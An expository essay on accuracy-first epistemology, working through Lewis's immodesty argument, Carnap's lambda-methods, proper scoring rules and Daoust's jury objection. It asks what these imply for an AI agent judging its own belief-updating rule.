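# Whether accuracy-based arguments justify an AI agent trusting its own belief-updating rule

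## What it means for an agent to trust its updating rule

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, philosophers use accuracy arguments to try to derive the rules of rational opinion from a single aim, that an agent's opinions should be as close to the truth as possible. They have used them to argue that degrees of belief must follow the axioms of probability, that an agent should plan to revise its degrees of belief by a particular formula when evidence arrives, and that a rational agent will rate its own way of responding to evidence at least as highly as any other it could use. Ginger Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, describes the wider programme, accuracy-first epistemology, as the attempt to justify every norm of belief in this way.

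The arguments are relevant to AI agents because these agents also form estimates from evidence, and people increasingly let them act on those estimates. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals such as acquiring knowledge and avoiding error without sustained human input, and whose actions shape what others come to know. When such an agent reviews its own work, it uses its updating rule to judge that same rule, so it is unclear how much a favourable verdict should count.

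### Credences, rules and accuracy

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow. If her credences are *coherent*, meaning they obey the probability axioms, she has credence 0.2 that it will stay dry.

Evidence is what the agent learns, and the accuracy literature usually represents it as a single proposition, such as "the barometer fell overnight". An *updating rule* is a function from each possible body of evidence to the credences to hold given that evidence. The forecaster's rule might set her credence in rain at 0.8 if the barometer fell and 0.4 if it held steady. The rule covers the reading she didn't get as well as the one she did, so it is a standing policy rather than a single change of mind.

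An *inaccuracy measure* scores how far credences lie from the truth, and lower is better. The *Brier score* squares the distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If it rains, the forecaster's 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The second miss is four times as large as the first and costs sixteen times as much. For a whole set of credences, one adds up the squares. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) puts a minus sign in front, so that higher is better; nothing turns on the choice.)

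Tonight the forecaster does not know which of the two scores she will get, but she can average them, weighting each by her credence in the outcome that produces it:

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

This is the *expected inaccuracy* of her credence in rain. It depends on the weights as well as the scores. A colleague whose credence in rain is 0.5 would weight the same two scores equally and expect her to score 0.34. The forecaster expects her credence to be fairly accurate while her colleague expects it to be poor, although neither has checked the weather yet. Expected inaccuracy is always relative to somebody's credences, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from cases where those credences belong to the agent being assessed.

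An agent can calculate the expected inaccuracy of a rule in the same way as that of a credence. For each way things might turn out, the agent works out what evidence it would receive, what credence the rule would produce from that evidence, and how inaccurate that credence would be. The rule's expected inaccuracy is the average of these inaccuracy scores.

### A worked case

An agent is inspecting a component and, before any test, has credence 0.3 that it is faulty and 0.7 that it is sound. The agent can run one test, which it believes comes out positive for 80% of faulty components and 10% of sound ones.

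The standard proposal for what to do with a test result is *conditionalisation*: on learning E, the new credence in each proposition is the old credence in it given E. That conditional credence is the old credence in the proposition and E together, divided by the old credence in E. Here the agent's credence that the component is faulty and will test positive is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Its credence that the component is sound and will test positive anyway is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. A positive result therefore takes its credence in a fault to

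0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 0.774

For a negative result the two parts are 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the credence in a fault falls to

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.63) = 0.087

The credence before the test is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. For this test, the agent's updating rule is the pair of posteriors 0.774 and 0.087. An agent that ignored the test would have a different rule, 0.3 and 0.3, and one that treated the test as infallible would have 1 and 0. The 80% and 10% figures are the agent's beliefs about the test, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that they are right.

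### Three questions about trust

David Lewis's 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods*, which began much of this discussion, defines trust in a weak sense. A person trusts an inductive method (later writers say "updating rule") if their degree of belief in any hypothesis, conditional on any evidence, is the one the method assigns. In this sense, trusting a rule just means having it as one's own. The agent with the component trusts the pair 0.774 and 0.087 because those are the credences it would move to, whether or not it has ever considered how good they are.

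Trust ordinarily involves more than this. Someone who trusts a thermometer has a high opinion of it, relies on it, and does not feel obliged to check it against a second one. These three attitudes raise separate questions about an updating rule, and an argument that answers one can easily be mistaken for an answer to the others.

A rule is *immodest* if an agent that uses it to estimate accuracies will find it at least as accurate as any available rival. Lewis argued that an agent cannot keep trusting a rule without this property. The comparison is limited to available rules because, as Schultheis notes, every coherent agent expects the least inaccuracy from an omniscient rule, which assigns credence 1 to all truths and 0 to all falsehoods, but nobody can follow that rule. Marc-Kevin Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, points out that Lewis's argument supports only the claim that an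 agent should take its standards to be among the best available, since two rules may tie.

*Does that expectation justify using the rule?* The agent with the component would estimate its rule's accuracy from its own three figures, 0.3, 80% and 10%. Suppose the test is in fact positive for half of all sound components. The agent is then *misspecified*, meaning wrong about how its evidence arises, and its posterior of 0.774 is far too high. It cannot detect the error by estimating the rule's accuracy, because that estimate uses the same mistaken 10%. An outside observer could instead judge the agent's beliefs against actual frequencies. Frank Ramsey stated this standard in a 1926 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. For someone who will always think in the same way about yellow toadstools, Ramsey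 wrote, the best degree of belief that one of them is unwholesome is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are.

Ranking an updating rule above its rivals does not by itself justify closing an inquiry, which means treating the question as settled and no longer gathering or reconsidering evidence. Lewis defines immodesty by comparing rival methods on a fixed body of evidence. That comparison can favour 0.774 over some other response to one positive test, but it has no bearing on whether to run a second test, which would change the evidence. An agent at 0.774 still gives the component a 0.226 chance of being sound. If a second test takes a minute and scrapping a sound part wastes a week, the agent should obviously run the test, however highly it rates its rule. Its rule already gives values for two test results as well as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts norms for gathering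 evidence among those that accuracy arguments might establish. But an argument for stopping needs premises about what further evidence might show and how much time or effort it would take to gather, and a ranking of rules on present evidence supplies neither.

### The updating rule of a learned system

A language model's updating rule is the mapping from its context, the text it is given, to the probabilities it states or implies. Unlike the rule of the agent with the component, this mapping could not be written on a card. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and they usually stay fixed while people use the system. These fixed weights determine the mapping. If the context describes a component and a positive test and asks how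 likely a fault is, the weights determine the model's answer, or the probabilities of its possible answers.

The idea that a network with frozen weights can learn is older than language models. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it to work on "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and to a 2001 experiment in which a trained network learned new regression tasks from examples in its input alone. Training on next-word prediction has the form this requires, because the network repeatedly makes a prediction and then receives the correct answer. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes a related technique, amortised inference, which does most of the computation for posteriors during training. A network learns a mapping from data to an approximate posterior, then applies it to new data in one quick pass. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang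 and colleagues, 2019) showed how networks with memory, trained across many tasks, come to behave "as if they had a probabilistic model" of them.

A mapping from context to probabilities need not be conditionalisation. *BED-LLM* (2025) writes *p*(*a* | *b*) for a conditional probability derived from a single joint distribution over *a* and *b*, and *p*(*a*; *b*) for any probability for *a* that depends on *b* in some way. Putting the test result into a model's context guarantees only the second. A model that moved from 0.3 to 0.5 on a positive result would still have an updating rule, but not the one computed above. Whether a model's answers express credences at all is disputed. *BASIL* (2025) avoids the dispute by adopting a working convention, which treats a model's beliefs as the probability estimates elicited from it and its updating as the change in those estimates when evidence is added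 to the prompt.

An agent's updating rule depends on more than its model's weights. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked language models to work out which of eight invented protein classes a specimen belonged to, given a prior and a full description of how each class behaves in each experiment. Without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, all five models they tested were far from the Bayesian posterior. Three of the five had such a mode, and they came close to the exact answer with it switched on. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro failed by reasoning alone but succeeded once it could run code. In each comparison, the mapping from evidence to probabilities changed although the weights stayed the same. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent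 that either has a language model state the new probability directly or has it judge only how typical the evidence looks under each hypothesis and computes the update with Bayes' rule. An assessment of the rule should therefore cover the weights together with the prompt, the reasoning budget, the tools and any surrounding program. Marchal and colleagues expect future agents to learn continuously from experience. If that learning alters the weights, an earlier assessment may no longer apply to the rule the agent uses.

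A system can also have a rule without knowing what it is. On Daoust's account, an agent possesses a standard if it relies on that standard, or is disposed to, when evaluating evidence. The agent need not endorse the standard or be able to state it. His example is neural networks, which people can rely on as standards while finding it hard to know how they work. Schultheis also distinguishes adopting a rule, which is planning to follow it, from actually following it. Filbry and colleagues found this difference in their reasoning models, which set up Bayes' rule correctly but sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in applying it. Even when the models reached a correct posterior, they usually kept re-checking it for thousands of redundant tokens (the short units of text that models process).

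### Why the agent cannot check from outside

The agent cannot check its rule's accuracy on the component at hand in the natural way, by comparing the rule's credence with the facts, because if it knew whether the component was faulty, it would have no use for the 0.774. Lewis made the general point that one cannot simply pick the most accurate method, only the one with the highest *estimated* accuracy, and that one needs a method to estimate anything, including the accuracy of methods.

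An agent can check its updating rule against past cases, but it has to use that same rule to interpret the results. Suppose it looks up the last hundred components that tested positive and counts how many proved faulty when somebody took them apart. If only forty were faulty, the agent should probably lower its confidence. But to apply this record to the next component, it has to judge whether that component comes from a similar batch, whether the engineers took apart a representative sample, and how much weight a hundred cases deserve against what it believed before. It makes those judgements with the rule it already has. Peter Lipton, in *Tracking Track Records*, accordingly classes the study of a method's track record as an inductive assessment of an inductive method. A second opinion from another system raises the same problem, since the agent must decide how far to believe that system.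 Checks are still useful because they bring in new evidence, which can change the agent's mind about its own reliability.

Accuracy arguments are attractive because they appear not to need a viewpoint outside the agent's own. One kind compares two sets of credences in every possible state of the world. If the second set is more accurate in all of them, the agent can see that it would do better to switch, without knowing which state is actual or giving any state more weight than another. The other kind uses the agent's current credences to calculate which rule has the lowest expected inaccuracy. For this calculation, the agent needs no facts about the component beyond its own 0.3, 80% and 10%, but the result can be no more reliable than those three numbers.

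## Lewis's argument that a trusted method must rate itself best

Lewis argued that estimates of accuracy can eliminate some updating rules, even if every such estimate has to come from an updating rule. He compared the problem to choosing a consumers' magazine when each magazine publishes its own ranking of consumers' magazines. The rankings can eliminate some magazines, but a reader can't use them to choose among the rest without first deciding which ranking to believe.

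Suppose a reader trusts *Consumer Bulletin* completely, then finds that it rates *Consumer Reports* a best buy and *Consumer Bulletin* unacceptable. Either she believes this rating and should change magazines, or she doesn't believe it and never trusted *Consumer Bulletin* completely. The same reasoning applies to updating rules. An agent uses its rule to estimate the accuracy of that rule and of each rival in some class. Trusting a rule means having the credences it assigns, so if a rival gets the higher estimate, the agent expects that rival to be more accurate. An agent that wants to be as accurate as possible should therefore switch to the rival, repeat the calculation with its new rule, and switch again if a third rule gets a higher estimate. The switching ends only at a rule whose user expects no rival to be more accurate, which is why Lewis calls immodesty a condition of "stable trust".

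The argument gives an agent a reason to leave a rule that fails the test but no comparable reason to adopt one that passes, and Lewis himself thought immodesty too easy to achieve to provide one. It also assumes that the agent cares about accuracy on the measure used in the calculation, can adopt the rival rule, and loses nothing by switching.

### Carnap's lambda-methods

How much the test helps depends on how many rules pass it. Lewis tried it on a family of rules that Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who worked on a formal logic of induction, had set out in 1952. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and a sample of n things contains n_i of kind i. The lambda-method with parameter λ gives the following credence that the next thing will be of kind i:

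(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

This amounts to adding λ imaginary things to the sample, split equally among the kinds, and then calculating the frequency. A larger λ makes the learner more cautious.

Suppose an inspector tests five components from a very large batch and finds four faulty and one sound. Each component is either faulty or sound, so k = 2. With λ = 1, her credence that the next component is faulty is 4.5/6 = 0.75. With λ = 10, it is 9/15 = 0.6. The choice of λ matters much less with more data. After 5,000 components, 4,000 of them faulty, the two values of λ give 0.7999 and 0.7994. At λ = 0 there are no imaginary components, so the credence equals the sample frequency, here 0.8. Philosophers call this the straight rule.

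To score these rules, Lewis borrowed an inaccuracy measure from Carnap. For any given make-up of the batch, it considers all the samples of some fixed size that one could draw from it. It applies the rule to each sample, compares the resulting estimate of each kind's share of the batch with the true share, and averages the squared errors. A small λ does well on this measure if nearly everything in the batch is of one kind, since even a small sample is then a good guide. A large λ does well if the batch is evenly mixed, because the imaginary things are already in the right proportions. Lewis showed that the λ with the lowest expected inaccuracy is

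λ′ = (1 − S) / (S − 1/k)

where S is the agent's own estimate of the sum of the squared shares. S would be 1 for a batch all of one kind and 1/k for an evenly mixed one. In a very large batch, it equals the agent's credence that two further components will be of the same kind.

That credence depends on the λ the agent already uses. With λ = 1, the inspector's credence that the next two components are both faulty is 4.5/6 × 5.5/7 = 0.589, and her credence that both are sound is 1.5/6 × 2.5/7 = 0.089. S is therefore 0.679, and the formula gives λ′ = 1.8. By her own lights, she should have been using a different rule. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

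| λ in use | Credence that the next component is faulty | S | λ with the lowest expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.733 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.679 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.600 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 9 |

Only an inspector who uses λ = 4 calculates that her own value of λ is best. Lewis proved more generally that, on this measure, for any sample from a finite population, exactly one lambda-method is immodest.

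Lewis rejected this apparent solution to the problem of choosing λ because the straight rule (λ = 0) is the only immodest method when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing. An inspector who has seen a single faulty component would have to be certain that the next is faulty too. Before seeing any components, she would have to be certain that any two of them are alike. In the empty case, the formula can lower λ very slowly. For a batch of 1,000 components, it lowers λ from 2 only to about 1.994 in one step, but repeated steps keep lowering it, and zero is the only value the formula leaves unchanged.

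Lewis called anyone who uses the straight rule in these cases a clear example of inductive unreason. But if only immodest lambda-methods are acceptable, an agent with such a sample has no acceptable way to form credences. Lewis kept the demand for immodesty and proposed looking for a wider class of methods or, preferably, a different measure of accuracy.

### Spielman's correction

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that the trouble came from a conceptual error in how Lewis had set up his equations. After correcting it, he found that all admissible lambda-methods are immodest and concluded that the criterion is "of no value" for choosing among them. Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, describes the remedy: an agent estimating accuracy on some evidence should disregard accuracy in circumstances that the evidence rules out.

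In the inspector's case, Carnap's measure applies each rule to fresh samples alone, without the five components she has already tested, but her estimate of S draws on those five. The figure of 1.8 is therefore the λ that, given what she believes about the batch, would best serve someone who had not seen her five components and had only a new sample to go on. That person might do best with a λ other than hers, since she needs a rule for responding to evidence that includes the five components.

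A simpler comparison uses the Brier score on the next component, with each inspector judged on the evidence she actually has. The inspector with λ = 1 has credence 0.75 in a fault. She expects that credence to score 0.1875 and the more cautious 0.6 to score 0.21. An inspector with λ = 10 has credence 0.6, which she expects to score 0.24, and she expects 0.75 to score 0.2625. Lower scores are better, so each expects her own credence to be more accurate and neither has a reason to switch.

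The two theorems seem to conflict when there is no evidence. Spielman's theorem implies that every lambda-method is immodest in that case, while Lewis's implies that only the straight rule is. Spielman's remedy does not seem to explain the difference, because without evidence nothing is ruled out. Lewis had considered a similar remedy in his original paper, averaging only over samples that include the one already observed, but rejected it because it left the no-evidence case unchanged. According to the abstract of his 1974 reply in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, the theorems do not really conflict, because they use slightly different measures of accuracy. How many rules are immodest therefore depends on the choice of measure, which the argument for immodesty does not settle.

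Spielman's result leaves immodesty of little use for choosing a rule. The inspectors with λ = 1 and λ = 10 disagree about the next component, but the immodesty requirement allows both to keep their rules. Judging which of them is too cautious requires other grounds, such as knowledge of how varied similar batches have been. Lewis had noted that the requirement would not help in choosing a method if every method turned out to be immodest.

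"Of no value" is too strong as a general verdict, because rules outside Carnap's family can fail the test. The agent in the earlier example had starting beliefs that implied a credence of 0.774 in a fault after a positive test. If its rule moves it only to 0.5, that response has an expected Brier score of 0.25 by those starting beliefs, which is worse than the 0.175 for 0.774. The immodesty test can expose this kind of mismatch between an agent's starting credences and its rule, but it is much less useful for deciding which credences to start with.

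### Which comparison the agent must win

Writers on immodesty differ on whether a method may tie with a rival. In 1971 Lewis required that a method be estimated at least as accurate as any rival, but his 1974 reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, requires a higher estimate than any rival's. Because rules can tie, the switching argument supports only the weaker, 1971 requirement. Daoust compares an agent with two equally good rules to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good stacks of hay and can go left while knowing that going right would have been just as good.

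The stricter demand is common in later work, usually as a condition on credences and the measures that score them. Pérez Carballo, in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, describes the well-known constraint that anyone with coherent credences must expect them to do better than any alternative. But some philosophers represent an uncertain agent by a set of probability functions, so its credence in rain might range from 0.3 to 0.6. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that no measure makes such opinions immodest in this strict sense, and they propose a milder form of immodesty.

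Whether a rule counts as best also depends on which rivals it is compared with. Besides the omniscient rule, Daoust excludes the rule of ignoring all misleading evidence, since an agent often cannot tell which evidence is misleading. The class of standards (his term for updating rules) that an agent can satisfy may also grow. If information scientists learn how to design a better algorithm, the rule that had been the best available to them may no longer be.

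Doubting one's rule is also different from doubting a particular belief. Daoust imagines two people who have the same evidence and take a test on the same list of propositions. One learns that she scored 80% and the other scored 90%. If she trusts the results, she has good reason to think the other person's standards are better than hers. But she doesn't know how the other person answered or which of her own answers were wrong, so for each question she can still think her answer is more likely to be right than its opposite.

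Someone who believes that a component is faulty, but thinks it would be more accurate to believe that it is sound, is very close to contradicting themselves. Daoust points out that one can explain what is wrong with this without any principle about immodesty. The test score reveals no such contradiction. It should probably still affect her credences. If she had been 95% sure of each answer, a score of 80% is a reason to be less sure of all of them, but she can become less sure without changing any answer.

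Immodesty in Lewis's sense also does not require an agent to be confident that her rule is *rational*. Adam Elga used Lewis's argument to defend a view about disagreement, and Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, replies that Lewis's condition concerns only expected accuracy. He describes a philosophy student who becomes less sure of her controversial opinions when she learns that experts disagree. More advanced students then tell her that a rational person relies on her own judgement and ignores such disagreement. She may come to think that they are probably right about rationality, but still expect her present way of forming credences to be more accurate than theirs.

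### Jurors who rate the jury above themselves

Daoust's main objection to immodesty concerns people who know that their group judges better than they do individually. He describes a jury of 99 people, each with a different standard for weighing evidence. They hear the same evidence and vote guilty or not guilty without discussing it. The majority's answer is then another standard, which recommends whatever most of the individual standards recommend.

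Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much better this majority standard can be. If each juror is right 60% of the time, and the jurors' errors are independent, a majority of the 99 is right about 98% of the time. In Daoust's example, each juror is right 90% of the time, so the majority is almost never wrong. A juror who knows these figures has to accept that the majority standard is more reliable than her own.

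The size of the gain depends heavily on how independent the jurors are. Suppose the evidence is misleading in a fifth of trials, and each juror is right 20% of the time in those trials and 70% of the time in the rest, which is still 60% overall. The majority then gets nearly all the misleading trials wrong and nearly all the others right, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more jurors cannot raise that much. A juror who relied on the 98% figure would trust the group too much, although she would still be correct to rate it above herself.

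Once the court announces the verdict, jurors can adopt it. Daoust agrees that doing so is not a sign of modesty, just as believing one's doctor is not. His objection concerns the time between the vote and the announcement. The jurors know one another's standards, so each could work out the majority's answer during that time, but if applying one standard takes five minutes, applying all 99 takes more than eight hours. A juror could also give up her own standard and suspend judgement, but she would lose a fairly reliable guide, and if every juror did this, there would be no majority standard left. Daoust concludes that she may keep her own standard while believing that a better one is available.

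Daoust argues that she cannot always vote by her old standard without believing what it recommends. He imagines a jury whose members have implants that record their beliefs directly as votes. He adds that insincere voting can destroy the trust that makes a jury useful, as it would if twelve jurors who all thought a defendant innocent voted to convict him.

Whether the juror is immodest depends on what her updating rule covers, which includes her response to the verdict as well as to the trial. Suppose she is right 60% of the time and plans to have credence 0.6 in her own answer until the announcement, then 0.98 in whatever the majority decided. She expects a Brier score of 0.24 before the announcement and about 0.02 after it. A rule that ignored the verdict would leave her at 0.24 throughout, so she expects her plan to do better. She can easily follow a rule of waiting and then deferring,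 and she already has that rule. She considers only the part she uses while waiting to be second-rate.

This answers much of the objection, but the eight-hour calculation is still an alternative to her rule while she waits for the announcement. It uses only evidence she already has, and it would give her the majority's answer sooner. If it is too laborious to count as available, her rule is among the best available to her and she is immodest. If it does count as available, she is modest until the announcement, and reasonable to be so. Daoust needs it to count as available, since his argument starts from the claim that the majority standard is available although hard to adopt. He restricts his conclusion to agents with limited capacities, because an ideal agent could apply all 99 standards without effort.

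Daoust also considers whether the example needs a jury, since any sufficiently laborious method might seem to raise the same difficulty. He compares the juror with a man alone on a desert island who can use a method that is 99% reliable and takes a week, or one that is 90% reliable and takes ten seconds. No verdict is coming, so the man can learn what the better method recommends only by using it, and Daoust thinks this puts more pressure on him to use it than a juror faces. How much pressure surely depends on the question. A week may be worth spending to find out whether the island's only spring is poisonous, but it would be wasted on finding out whether it will rain this afternoon. Lewis's argument compares the two methods by expected accuracy alone, so it ranks the slow one first in both cases.

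## Accuracy measures and the argument for coherent credences

The dispute between Lewis and Spielman showed that which rules count as immodest depends on the measure of accuracy. An agent's high rating of its own rule therefore means little without a reason to use that measure. Most writers require the measure to be strictly proper, which means that every coherent agent expects its own credences to be the most accurate. Under some further conditions, strict propriety also implies that every incoherent agent could have had credences that were more accurate however the world turned out. This second result is the main accuracy argument for obeying the probability axioms.

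### Strict propriety

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that a bent coin will land heads, and it uses the Brier score to compare possible credences in heads. By its own lights, a credence of c has an expected inaccuracy of

0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c² = (c − 0.6)² + 0.24

The squared term on the right is zero when c = 0.6 and positive otherwise, so the agent expects its own credence to score 0.24 and every other credence to score more. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give the example of someone who considers announcing 0.65 when her real credence is 0.6, which would raise her expected score from 0.24 to 0.2425. By the same algebra, an agent with any starting credence p expects its inaccuracy score to rise by (c − p)² if it moves from p to c.

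An inaccuracy measure is *strictly proper* if every coherent agent expects its own credences to be less inaccurate than any others. Some measures that look as sensible as the Brier score fail this test. Under straight distance, for example, a credence of c in heads scores 1 − c if the coin lands heads and c if it lands tails. An agent whose credence in heads is 0.6 therefore expects a score of 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c, or 0.6 − 0.2c. This falls as c rises, from 0.48 at the agent's own credence to 0.40 at c = 1. An agent that accepted this measure, like one in an example of Christensen's, would expect to reduce its inaccuracy by becoming certain of heads without new evidence.

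In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce uses a fair die to show how badly straight distance can go wrong. For each of the six faces, an agent that believes the die is fair has credence 5/6 that it will not land on that face. Whichever face comes up, five of these propositions are true and one is false, so the distances add up to 5 × 1/6 + 5/6 = 1.67. An agent certain of all six propositions would be wrong about one and would score 1. Straight distance therefore favours an inconsistent set of certainties over the obvious credences in every outcome. The Brier score reverses the order, giving the obvious credences 0.83 and the certainties 1.

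The logarithmic score is a second strictly proper measure. It is −ln c if the coin lands heads and −ln(1 − c) if it lands tails, where ln is the natural logarithm. The agent's expected score is −0.6 ln c − 0.4 ln(1 − c). Setting its slope to zero gives 0.6/c = 0.4/(1 − c), and the only solution is c = 0.6. Confident errors cost far more on this measure than on the Brier score. If the coin lands heads, a credence of 0.01 in heads scores 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the logarithmic score, and a credence of 0 has an infinite logarithmic score. (Language models learn to predict text mainly by minimising a score of this kind.)

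Infinitely many other measures are strictly proper. Joyce gives a recipe for them, based on work by the statistician Mark Schervish. The penalty for credence in a truth can be almost any function that falls as the credence rises, and strict propriety then fixes the penalty for credence in a falsehood, up to a constant. Even straight distance can serve as the penalty for truths, but the penalty for credence c in a falsehood must then be −c − ln(1 − c), which is 0.32 at c = 0.6, 1.40 at c = 0.9, and grows without limit as c approaches 1. Using straight distance for both truths and falsehoods fails because its penalty for confidence in falsehoods is too small to balance its reward for confidence in truths.

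### Reasons for requiring it

By definition, a coherent agent using a strictly proper measure rates its own credences best. Using such a measure to show that rational agents must be immodest in this sense is circular if the measure was chosen because rational agents must be immodest. Horowitz's *Guesswork* (2026) explicitly treats immodesty as a test that any account of accuracy must pass. That is a reasonable way to choose a measure, but it provides no independent support for immodesty.

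Joyce's defence has two premises. The first, much like Lewis's argument, is that modest credences undermine themselves. He compares having them to thinking "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The second, as John Norton describes it in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, is that any coherent credences could be the rational ones to hold. For any coherent credences about the faces of a die, one can imagine a die weighted to match, and someone who knew nothing about the next throw except the weighting should surely have those credences. A measure should therefore not make any coherent credences modest, and only strictly proper measures meet that condition. Joyce can use this result to argue that credences should be coherent, but using it to argue that rational agents rate themselves best would be circular, because the first premise, unlike the second,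 already assumes immodesty.

Allan Gibbard's argument, as Horowitz describes it, is based on the use of credences in guiding action. An agent is preparing for a series of bets at varying odds and must choose which credences to bet with. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a coin lands heads, and its price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1. The agent buys whenever the price is below its chosen credence. If its real credence is 0.6 but it bets as though it were 0.7, it will buy tickets priced between 60p and 70p, each of which it expects to return only 60p. If it bets as though its credence were 0.5, it will pass up tickets priced between 50p and 60p, on which it expects a profit. It therefore expects to make the most money by betting with its real credence of 0.6.

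Someone who knew how the coin would land would buy all of these tickets if it would land heads and none if it would land tails. Compared with that person, an agent betting with credence c loses (1 − c)²/2 on average if the coin lands heads and c²/2 if it lands tails, which is half the Brier score. If some prices are more likely than others, the losses give a different strictly proper measure, provided that no range of prices is impossible. Otherwise, different credences can do equally well. For example, an agent that only ever saw tickets at 25p, 50p and 75p would do equally well with any credence between 0.5 and 0.75. Gibbard's argument does not assume immodesty, but it replaces the aim of believing accurately with the aim of acting well. He accepts this, and doubts that strictly proper measures really measure closeness to the truth.

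Richard Pettigrew's 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* derives strict propriety from axioms about inaccuracy. Norton discusses three of them. One is that an agent's total inaccuracy is the sum of the inaccuracies of its individual credences, and another is that inaccuracy varies continuously with credence. The third, Decomposition, is a compromise between closeness to the truth and calibration, which can conflict. Suppose it rains on two days out of four. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day is calibrated, because it rains on half of those days. One who gives 0.9 on the two wet days and 0.1 on the two dry days is much closer to the truth but isn't calibrated, because it rains on all the days she gives 0.9. None of these axioms refers to immodesty, so the derivation is not openly circular, but people can reasonably reject them. Norton asks why inaccuracies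 should add up. Five inaccuracies of 0.1 have the same total as four of 0.01 and one of 0.46, and it is far from obvious that the two sets of credences are equally inaccurate.

Weak propriety requires only that no coherent agent expect other credences to be more accurate than its own. Unlike strict propriety, it allows ties. Pruss (2022) remarks that weak propriety is quite plausible, but that strict propriety, which the argument for coherence needs, is harder to defend. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein show in *Strict Propriety is Weak* that strict propriety follows from weak propriety if total inaccuracy is the sum of the inaccuracies of individual credences and if moving a credence towards the truth always makes it more accurate.

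The case of a single proposition shows why. Suppose an agent with credence 0.6 in heads expected 0.8 to be exactly as accurate as 0.6. By weak propriety, it does not expect 0.7 to be more accurate than 0.6, so it does not expect 0.7 to be more accurate than 0.8 either. A credence of 0.8 is more accurate than 0.7 if the coin lands heads and less accurate if it lands tails. An agent with credence 0.7 gives more weight to heads than the first agent does, so it must expect 0.8 to be more accurate than its own 0.7. Weak propriety rules that out, so the first agent cannot expect 0.6 and 0.8 to be equally accurate.

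Lewis's switching argument supports only the requirement that allows ties, so this proof gives his followers a stronger conclusion. It also limits the ties that Daoust allows, since an agent with a precise credence of 0.6 can't regard 0.7 as equally good on such a measure. But the proof assumes weak propriety, which is itself a mild form of immodesty, so it gives someone who doubts that assumption no reason to accept the stronger result.

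### Scoring the guesses that credences license

Horowitz's own account treats a credence as accurate to the extent that it licenses true guesses, without using a measure of distance from the truth. Given a forced choice between two propositions, an agent should guess the one in which it has the higher credence, and the guess counts only if exactly one of the two is true. Suppose one agent has credence 0.8 in rain and another has 0.6. Both will guess rain over no rain. But if they have to choose between rain and heads on a coin with a known 0.7 chance of heads, the first will guess rain and the second heads.

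To argue for immodesty, Horowitz imagines an agent that can choose any credences to guess with in an exam. The exam has one such question, which the agent does not know in advance. If its credence in rain is 0.8 and it takes 0.6 into the exam instead, it will guess heads on the question about the coin, although it thinks rain is more likely. If it takes 0.9, it will guess rain even when the coin has a 0.85 chance of heads. Any change in a credence leads to a guess that the agent itself considers worse, as long as it has an opinion about some proposition whose credence lies between the old and new values. Its own credences are then the single best choice.

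The condition about propositions in between is demanding, because there must be such a proposition for every possible change. Horowitz describes two people, Tim and Jim, who have opinions only about whether it is raining. Tim's credence in rain is 0.8 and Jim's is 0.6. They make the same single guess, so neither can regard his own credence as better. To fix this, she suggests that a rational agent must treat as possible a factory that makes coins of every weighting, and must match its credences to those weightings.

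Horowitz also tries to do without the condition by pairing a proposition in which the agent has credence 0.8 with one of the opposite truth value, in which its credence is a random number. If the agent adopts credence c in the first proposition, it expects to guess correctly with probability 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c). That is 68% if it keeps its credence at 0.8 and 74% if it raises it to 0.9. The probability keeps rising until c = 1, which is the same problem that straight distance has. Horowitz's account therefore gives a reason for immodesty without choosing a penalty function, but only to agents with an extremely full set of opinions.

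### The dominance argument

The comparisons so far have used expected inaccuracy, which takes its weights from credences already assumed to be coherent. The argument that credences *should* be coherent instead compares scores in each possible world. A possible world is one complete way the relevant propositions could be true or false. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in both p and not-p. These add up to 1.2, but the probability axioms require 1. If p is true, the agent's Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52. If p is false, the two terms swap and the score is still 0.52. An agent with credence 0.5 in each would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both worlds. The first agent is *dominated*, meaning that a single alternative is more accurate in every world.

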